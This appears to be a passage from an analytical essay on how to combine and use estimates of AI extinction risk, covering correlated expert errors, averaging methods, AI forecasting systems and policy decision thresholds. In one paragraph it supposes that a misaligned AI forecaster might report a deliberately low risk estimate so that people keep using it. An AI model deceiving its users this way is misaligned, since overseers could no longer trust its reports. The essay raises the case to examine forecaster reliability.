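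For the five forecasters, the advantage is 0.036. If humanity survives, the mean scores 0.017 and the average individual 0.053. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.755 and 0.791. So for a reader who doesn't know whom to trust, the mean is a better choice than a forecaster picked at random. But four of the five individuals will beat the mean if humanity survives, and despite its guaranteed advantage over the average individual, the mean may still be far from a good estimate.

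For that, people's errors have to cancel, which they do only to the extent that they are independent. Let *σ*² be the variance of one person's error, measured in log-odds, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two people. If nobody is biased, the variance of the error in an average of *n* people is

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

The second part shrinks towards zero as the number of respondents, *n*, grows, but the first stays at *ρσ*². In the table, a typical individual gets the odds wrong by a factor of 10.

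| People averaged | Typical error if independent | Typical error if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 5.1 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten thousand estimates reduces random error no more than averaging two independent ones. In general, a correlation of *ρ* makes the group equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent people. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways that combining forecasts can help, which are removing bias, bringing in more information and cancelling noise. A large survey mainly cancels noise.

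Nobody knows *ρ* for estimates of AI extinction, because measuring errors requires outcomes. But there are several reasons to think it is high. One is that the people making the estimates have read the same work. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a search of two forums for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities. It found eleven, of which one was Carlsmith's and the other ten were reviews of Carlsmith that put new numbers on his premises. If his six premises leave out an important route to disaster or to safety, all eleven are wrong in the same direction.

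Shared training can have the same effect. Machine-learning researchers learn from the same textbooks and work on similar systems. Superforecasters have in common a habit of starting from base rates and expecting slow change, which served them well on the questions that earned them the title. When they and the domain experts forecast AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, so averaging the two would not have removed the error. (AI models that learned from much the same text may have this problem too.)

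Self-selection can bias a field's estimates even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose 1,000 students hear the arguments about AI, and 100 come away thinking the risk is 20% while 900 think it is 1%. Half of the worried students take jobs in AI safety, and so do 2% of the others. The field then has 50 people at 20% and 18 people at 1%. Its mean is 15%, compared with 2.9% among all the students, and its median is 20% instead of 1%. These differences come entirely from who joined the field, since nobody changed their mind, so surveying ten times as many of its members would give the same answer.

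### Treating each estimate as data

In 1974, the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed a way to avoid choosing an average at all. On his approach, a listener treats each expert's statement as a piece of evidence, in the way that a doctor treats a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. The listener starts with their own odds of catastrophe and multiplies them by

P(all the reports, given catastrophe) ÷ P(all the reports, given no catastrophe).

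*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts this with taking a weighted average of the experts' answers, which doesn't use the listener's own opinion.

A listener can use this likelihood ratio to judge one expert's 10%, but with several experts the listener also has to consider how their reports depend on one another. Suppose again that the listener starts at 2% and that an expert would say 10% in 60% of doomed worlds and 20% of safe ones. Hearing that expert say 10% triples the listener's odds, which raises the probability to 5.8%. If a second, equally good expert independently says 10%, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 15.5%, but it stays at 5.8% if the second expert is merely repeating the first.

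If the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise thinks independently, then once the first has said 10%, the second will say it in 80% of doomed worlds and 60% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio for the second report is only 1.33, and the listener's estimate ends at 7.5%. Similarly, a hundred signatures on an open letter may provide little more evidence than the first few if most of the signatories heard the argument from one another.

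Morris's method is correct in principle, and it explains why none of the averages is right in every case. It also allows for experts who exaggerate. But the listener has to estimate how likely every possible combination of reports would be if catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it weren't. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could say where such a detailed model would come from, or how a group could agree on one. Two listeners can also legitimately reach different figures after hearing the same five experts, so the method can't produce an official number for a panel.

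Another approach is to give some experts more weight than others. Baron and colleagues found that weighting people by their self-rated expertise improved the group's forecasts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a stricter method for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers only the researchers know. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be useful. Those who do badly may get zero weight.

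Cooke's weights have usually outperformed equal weights when the weights were set on some test questions and the panel was scored on others, though by less than when the same questions were used for both. Weighting could greatly change the mean for the five AI forecasters. Weights of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and zero, from the lowest forecast to the highest, would lower it to 2%, and the reverse order would raise it to 24%.

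Suitable test questions are hard to find. A volcanologist can be tested on past eruptions, which are the same kind of event as the next one, but there are no past AI takeovers to ask about. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour the domain experts, and questions about climate technology would favour the superforecasters, so the choice of questions would partly determine the combined estimate. Using all the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament would avoid that choice, but accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction, so weighting by it would probably leave the average about where it was.

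### From 18.7% to 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much a combined figure can differ from the opinions that went into it. The essay, written for a competition held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, is based on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, they gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the group's typical answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. When the survey asked for that probability directly, the typical answer was 23.2%.

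The essay's estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results from 5,000 simulations the author ran. Each simulation picked a respondent at random for each of the six steps, used that person's answer for that step, and multiplied the six answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method to study how many alien civilisations we should expect to find. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100%.

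Readers objected to that last step. The essay describes the simulations as worlds we might be living in, some safe and some dangerous. If so, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean, which was about 9.7%. The most dangerous 5% of these worlds, each with a risk of at least 50%, alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is more than 1.6%.

To see the objection in a simpler case, suppose a coin toss decides whether an aircraft gets an engine with a 1% chance of failing or one with a 49% chance. The chance that its engine fails is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and an insurer who used that figure would set premiums too low to cover its claims. The *Reactor Safety Study* made much the same mistake when it took the geometric mean of two models of control-rod failure that couldn't both be right.

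The comparison with alien civilisations doesn't justify the 1.6%, because it averages numbers of civilisations rather than probabilities. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, which is a poor guide to whether any exist. But for someone who considers two levels of risk equally likely, the overall probability is their average.

The essay's author replied that the 5,000 results could also be seen as a collection of forecasts, for which many people prefer the geometric mean of odds, and that the choice of average mattered less than the whole distribution. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean when a reader hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The ordinary mean is right if exactly one of the experts has the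 correct probability and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have partial evidence and rough judgement. The essay describes low-risk and high-risk worlds, which fits the first case, so its critics were right on this point.

Using the distribution doesn't solve everything either, because drawing each step's estimate from a different person creates combinations of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose half of the respondents are pessimists who give each of the six steps 90%, and the other half are optimists who give each step 30%. The pessimists' estimates multiply to 53% and the optimists' to 0.07%, so the average across respondents is 27%. If a simulation picks a new person for each step, nearly every result mixes the two views, and the average falls to 4.7%. The author warns that the method is very sensitive to correlations between the steps.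 How much this matters would be easy to check by multiplying each respondent's own six answers before averaging.

Zeros were a problem here too, so the author changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. Answers of 99.9% stayed as they were, so a respondent who answered 100% counted as less sure than one who answered 99.9%.

Respondents who considered themselves experts gave higher numbers, with a typical direct answer of 39.1%. Most of the difference came from one step, whether an AI that had begun to seize power would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The self-described experts gave this a 76% chance, compared with 57% for the whole group. The author attributes their greater worry to self-selection, since people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to study its dangers.

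### What a median means when there are two camps

A median is easiest to understand when most estimates lie near it. If a hundred people's estimates cluster around 3%, the median describes a typical member of the group. But after eight weeks of argument, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%, and a median for both groups together could have fallen almost anywhere in between.

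Suppose that 50 people estimate the risk at 0.1% and 51 estimate it at 20%. The median is 20%, but if two people in the higher group drop out, it falls to 0.1%, even though nobody has changed their mind. When opinion is split like this, the median shows only which group is larger, and that depends on whom the organisers invited. The mean is steadier, at about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to about 1.6%, but neither figure matches anyone's estimate.

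A mean of 10% can still be useful to somebody who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, since it is that person's probability of extinction. But it doesn't show how quickly that probability should change with new evidence. If the pessimists give an AI a 50% chance each year of illegally acquiring a fortune in computing power, and the optimists give it 5%, three years without a case should reduce the 10% to about 2.6%. If all 101 people had said 10% and agreed about how likely such a case was, the same three years need not have changed their estimates much.

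*Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of the subject, also covers imprecise probabilities, which let a group report a range instead of a single figure. The five forecasters would then report "between 0.1% and 50%". A range shows the disagreement, but its limits are the two most extreme estimates, so adding more people can widen it but not narrow it.

Honest estimates of the risk of AI extinction differ by factors of a hundred or more, so it is better to publish the whole distribution alongside any average. The organisers could simply report how many respondents gave estimates below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%, and how the respondents were chosen. Readers could then see whether there were two camps and combine the estimates using whichever rule suited their purpose. If there are two camps, the organisers should also publish each camp's estimates for the separate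 steps, to show where the camps disagree. In the survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, experts and others largely agreed about how hard it would be to build a safe AI but disagreed about whether people could stop an unsafe one.

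## Do AI forecasters supply an independent estimate?

In 2026, some AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters. If their mistakes were unrelated to the mistakes human forecasters share, adding even a few AI systems to a human panel would make the panel's average forecast more accurate.

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

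### The questions they were good at

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems against superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and the other half from prediction sites. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, quotes two of these in its reply, *Not So Fast*: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

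Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, even though teams forecast better. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison with two-year-old human forecasts grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Metaculus (2026) releases new topical questions every week. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, mentions one about election results in Ethiopia and another that depended on the Pope's travel schedule. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville calls such AI successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

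Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals.

Nearly all of these questions resolve within months. All 297 in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, for example, resolved between January and May 2026. An AI forecaster's good record on elections and share prices may therefore not carry over to extinction, which is the objection Narayanan and Kapoor make to human forecasters.

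### The price in the prompt

Even a good score on ForecastBench may owe a lot to human judgement. For questions from prediction sites, the forecasters see the site's current price, which is already a forecast by its users. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of entries tested. (The scoring uses a price ten days newer than the one the entrants saw, which is a little hard on them.)

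ForecastBench also runs some ordinary models twice, with and without the market price. Their typical score is 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so nearly all of the models' apparent skill on these questions came from the price. The best entrant, Cassi's system, beat the unchanged price by about six points, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, beat it by about five.

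There is no useful market price for human extinction, but an AI system can find many published estimates and may treat them as it would a market price.

### Four models and a median

Harford's figures for a disaster killing a billion people came from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in September (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The Institute uses the four models that score highest on an index combining many AI benchmarks, taking at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The forecasts run weekly, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

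The table compares the models' median probabilities of a global catastrophe, as of 10 September, with those the Institute's panel of human experts gave in May and June.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 are two and a half to three times those of the Institute's expert panel, so the models evidently don't just copy the panel. (Harford quoted a figure below 5% for 2050, perhaps from another week's run.) The models' figures for different deadlines are also consistent with each other. They gave a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within 12 months. Their figures for later deadlines imply a yearly risk of about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050 and about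 half that afterwards, which makes sense if the most dangerous period is still some years away.

The dashboard reports an unweighted median, so one odd answer can't move the result very far. Giving some models more weight would require knowing which of them judge catastrophes best, and no record exists that would show this. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6% and the mean was about 5.25%, so the choice of average matters little here.

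The four models on the dashboard come from two companies, so they are a small and closely related group. The Forecasting Research Institute cites the July result on ForecastBench as "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available, but the three companies it named in July built none of these four models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

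### The same question, put to 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. The models couldn't search the web, and Kauk averaged five answers from each.

| | AI researchers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
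| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately, because the models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and their developers then trained them further in how to answer. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk points out that more models may have mentioned them in reasoning the study did not analyse.

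If each model's estimate is the average of what people have written about AI risk, plus a small error of its own, then the spread of 4.6 points measures only those errors. If the writers had overestimated the danger tenfold, the models' estimates would be just as close together, but all about ten times too high.

If AI were harmless but people had written the same books, surveys and forum posts, the models would have learned from the same text and would probably still give the same 10% estimate. For someone who already knows what people have written, the likelihood ratio of the models' answer is therefore close to 1, and 241 answers provide little more evidence than one. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors that limit human panels.

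Newer models' estimates are also closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones, but the later models' estimates were no higher or lower overall. The narrower spread may come from better analysis of the problem or from more shared training data.

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: a typical model gave about 7% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Compared with models set to a medium level of reasoning, models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best estimate, but the upper end of their 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher. If more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, the true figure may be above 10%. But expensive models may also have absorbed more of the pessimistic literature,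 or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk treats both results only as associations.

A direct test would be to train a model on text with every published estimate removed. If the model still answered 10%, we would know it wasn't copying the number, though it might still be repeating people's arguments. Kauk suggests such a test for future work.

### What machines can do that panels can't

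AI forecasters could solve part of the problem of checking small probabilities because they can answer tens of thousands of questions, which no human panel would do. Testing the models' figure for 2030, 0.47%, would take forecasts of about 640 similarly unlikely events and cost about $5,000 at Alexander's price of $8 a forecast. Testing their figure for the next 12 months, 0.01%, would take 30,000 events and cost $240,000.

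Some suitable questions already exist. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and the organisers could score the unlikely events separately. The hard part would be finding thousands of events that are both very unlikely and independent of each other. The models would also have to answer before the outcomes were known, or they could have read them. A good result would rule out a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but it would still be unclear whether the models understood existential risk from AI.

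Researchers could also use AI models to test how much the wording matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and the examples, the public's estimates of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. People remember earlier versions of a question, but a model can start afresh each time, so researchers could try a hundred versions on the same model in an afternoon. Kauk used one English prompt that asked for a number between 0 and 1. If asking for "1 in X" produced one in ten thousand instead of 10%, we should stop quoting either estimate.

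Asking the same question every week can show whether news changes the estimates, but only if the forecasters stay the same. The dashboard uses whichever models currently have the highest benchmark scores. If a new model that gave 7% for 2050 replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.5%, even without any news. The Institute could separate the effect of news from the effect of changing models by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks. It would also need to allow for chance variation, because in Kauk's study differences between models and settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in single answers. The rest came from models answering the same question differently on different runs.

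### Conditional forecasts

The dashboard also shows how the forecast risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the benchmark index in six months, then forecasts the probability of catastrophe assuming a higher or lower score than expected. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

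Such answers have to be consistent with each other. In a simplified example, if a score above the median would multiply the estimate by 1.42, a score below the median must multiply it by 0.58, or the average won't equal the original forecast. Anyone could run thousands of these checks on a model, but most people would lose patience after answering a few.

But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and AI systems have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant difference about a year ago. Experts Alexander spoke to think AI has improved since but is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

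Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A high benchmark score might be associated with more danger because capable AI is dangerous, or because companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Lowering the score would by itself reduce the risk only in the first case. To study this, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare an AI's forecast of the change's effect with the result. Researchers can't rerun the real world this way, but the experiment should at least show whether AI systems can tell causes from correlations.

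### AI forecasting AI

AI forecasters have been least reliable about AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem, and events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to dismiss. These errors also bear on whether AI forecasts are independent, because AI forecasters made the same mistake as human ones, and averaging their estimates would not have corrected it.

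If the models still forecast progress that is too slow, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are probably too low. The factor of 1.42 gives a rough idea of the effect by 2030, but it covers only six months of faster progress and comes from a conditional forecast, a type AI systems have had difficulty with.

An AI forecaster is one of the systems whose safety is in question. An AI that was pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended might give a low estimate so that people would keep using it. As an invented example, suppose such a system would put the risk below 1% nine times in ten, and a safe one six times in ten. An estimate below 1% should then raise the listener's odds that the system is dangerous by half. The models in Kauk's study mostly gave much higher estimates, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, so they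 showed no sign of such concealment. Developers also have a commercial interest in what their models say about AI risk. However, models that anyone can download gave about the same estimates as the others, and Chinese models gave only slightly higher estimates than American ones.

A model's estimate might, on the other hand, reflect information about AI that people don't have. Kauk cites experiments in which models could predict, to some degree, which questions they would answer correctly, and could describe tendencies they had acquired in training. This information is unreliable, and it concerns present models, while most of the risk people worry about comes from systems nobody has built yet. Kauk proposes checking whether the estimates vary with the models' measured capabilities. If they did, even in models trained without any published p(doom), there would be some reason to think the estimates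 added to what people had already written.

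## What use can a decision-maker make of these numbers?

Experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of eight on the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and individuals differ by far more. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy, including restrictions on AI, on any of these estimates. They don't object to companies using the estimates for their own decisions.

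Their argument starts from what a government owes the public. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because other people can take them or leave them. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly imposes a cost on everyone who would have benefited. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the government needs reasons that the public can examine. If its reason is a probability, the forecaster has to show where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases, theory or forecasting record that could convince a sceptic about AI extinction. (They overstate how hard it is to catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, but a good record on other events is still weak evidence of skill on this one.)

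They conclude that governments should reject policies that seem compelling only if the risk is high, particularly restrictions on AI development. They think governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why experts might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. They defend this omission by arguing that people who use high estimates to call for limits on others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

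### Their later position

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and added that it is unclear how to quantify the damage done by violating this principle of liberal democracy. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains which policies they consider extraordinary. Such policies tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification has to be. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary tests before a model's release fairly low on this scale and call export controls on chips modest.

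Instead, they favor resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, a government could pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals and power grids, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation would gain a few months at most, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still want resilience to become central, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They plan to test repeatedly whether it can, to get early warnings. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

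This position leaves more room for restrictions than the 2024 essay did. But if a more extraordinary policy needs a stronger justification, somebody has to judge whether the danger is great enough to justify the policy, which is hard without some idea of how likely the danger is.

### Doing nothing also relies on an estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy to look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that those policies help if the risk is high.

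Resilience may fail that test. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people can't defend themselves with AI if both the defenders' and the attackers' systems pursue their own goals. Better screening of DNA orders would help against a terrorist but would do little against an AI that had taken control of the screening.

The AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were sure it didn't exist. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated the new coronavirus's growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic with people who expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. Waiting until nobody could dispute the danger would have meant acting too late. One well-chosen case proves little, and the AI Futures Project mentions the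 Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a possible counterexample. Its forecasters reply that they only want governments to use the best judgement available, as with any other uncertain danger. They add that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

Knowing little about a danger is also no reason to start from a low estimate. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that someone with no reason to favour one answer over another should put the risk higher than a calculation that treats the layers as independent would give, because the layers may fail together. With four independent layers, each as likely to fail as to hold, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the layers either all fail or all hold together, the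 chance is 50%.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether people who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible, or think society should ignore it even though it isn't. Officials can decline to answer, but they still have to decide what to do. If they reject a measure that would be worth taking at any risk above 2%, they are acting as if the risk were no higher than 2%, unless they have another reason to reject it.

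### When the disagreement matters

Officials can work out where this dividing line falls before they look at any forecasts. Suppose a catastrophe with probability *p* would cause a loss *L*, and a measure costing *C* would remove a tenth of the risk. The expected loss is *pL* without the measure and 0.9*pL* + *C* with it. The measure is therefore worth taking when 0.1*pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

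*p* > 10*C*/*L*.

As an example, put the loss at $100 trillion, which is less than the world economy produces in a year.

| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if the risk is above | Estimate of 0.1% | Estimate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | take it | take it |
| $200 billion | 2% | reject it | take it |
| $2 trillion | 20% | reject it | reject it |

Someone who gives 0.1% and someone who gives 10% should agree to spend the $5 billion and not the $2 trillion. They disagree only about the $200 billion measure, which would be worth funding at the experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Officials can tell whether a dispute about p(doom) matters by checking whether serious estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which a measure becomes worth its cost.

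Decision-makers should then vary the other inputs, which may be just as uncertain. If the loss were ten times larger, the threshold for the $200 billion measure would fall to 0.2%, and the superforecasters' estimate would justify it too. If the measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 20%. If restricting AI development increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against restriction. Their dispute with people who want restrictions is therefore partly about what restrictions would do, and better estimates of p(doom) would not settle it.

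The calculation stops being useful if people count extinction as an infinite loss, because the threshold is then zero and any measure that lowers the risk at all is justified, whatever harm it does. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Treating the loss as finite avoids the problem, but they object that a 1% risk to billions of lives would still seem to justify drastic measures. Such a risk does justify a lot, since a measure that cut it from 1% to 0.9% for 8 billion people would save 8 million lives on average. Whether it justifies stopping AI development also depends on what would be lost by stopping, including any lives that AI would have saved.

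The exact estimate may hardly matter for decisions about safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much a planner acting for humanity as a whole would pay to avoid extinction after an AI takeover. It finds that the planner would pay large amounts even if the risk was low, and might prefer not to build the AI if nothing could reduce the risk to zero. These results assume a limit to how much additional wealth can improve people's lives in any one year. Without that limit, the benefits of a rich enough future could outweigh the chance of extinction, but the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

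### Using a range instead of one number

A decision-maker who can't justify choosing 0.1% or 10% could use the whole range. This approach, called imprecise probability, represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities they consider compatible with the evidence. For a single event, the set is usually a range. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% would pay up to $0.10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would sell one for $10 or more. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell.

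One decision rule for such a range is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the $200 billion measure, the worst case is a 10% risk. The expected loss is then $10 trillion without the measure and $9.2 trillion with it, so officials following the rule would take the measure. But for this measure, the rule gives the same answer as assuming the risk is 10%. If a single forecaster persuaded officials to extend the range to 50%, the rule would require them to act as if the risk were 50%.

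A more permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Under this rule, officials should take the $5 billion measure, because it is worth taking at every probability in the range, but they may either take or reject the $200 billion measure. New evidence may not help much, because it moves both ends of the range. For example, evidence that doubles everybody's odds changes a range of 0.1% to 10% into 0.2% to 18%. Even if a very wide range honestly describes what people know, it may not be enough for officials to decide.

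Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, prefers to report the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the degree of *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. You might estimate the probability as 1/3 from the three sides you have seen.

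Lohn shows that two experts could both give a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe on very different evidence. One might have evidence that counts 25% for catastrophe and 75% against it, with nothing left unknown. The other might have evidence that counts 0.1% for it and 0.3% against it, with the remaining 99.6% unknown. The probabilities match because both experts have three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. But the plausibility of catastrophe, meaning the share that does not count against it, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

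Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are useful because they expose guesswork that a single number hides. But a range from a belief of 0.1% to a plausibility of 99.7% is as hard for officials to use as any other very wide range.

### Likelihood and confidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser keep the single probability but treat confidence in it separately. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and think AI risk estimates do poorly on evidence and range of opinion.

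The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, also rates likelihood and confidence separately. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The panel normally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high, but it can still warn about other outcomes. In 2021, it wrote that it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It gave this outcome low confidence and no probability. A report on AI could describe extinction in the same way. People can act on such a warning, as a city does when it plans its sea defences.

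Confidence in an estimate doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose two officials both put the risk at 3%, one after years of research and the other after a guess, and both have to accept or reject the $200 billion measure today. Their expected losses are the same, so they should make the same choice. But if waiting could bring better information, the official who guessed has much more reason to wait.

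### When to find out more first

Information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. The $5 billion measure is worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, so a study to determine which is right would not help with that decision.

Suppose officials considering the $200 billion measure think there is a 20% chance that the true risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. Their overall estimate is 2.08%, just above the threshold, and acting now has an expected net benefit of $8 billion. If they could first learn which figure was right, they would act only if the risk was 10%, for a net benefit of $800 billion. There is a 20% chance that the risk is that high, so waiting to find out has an expected value of $160 billion.

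Real studies are sometimes wrong. If a study reports danger 80% of the time when the risk is 10%, and 10% of the time when it is 0.1%, acting only if it reports danger would be worth about $113 billion before paying for the study. Officials could spend up to $105 billion on the study and still do at least as well as by acting now.

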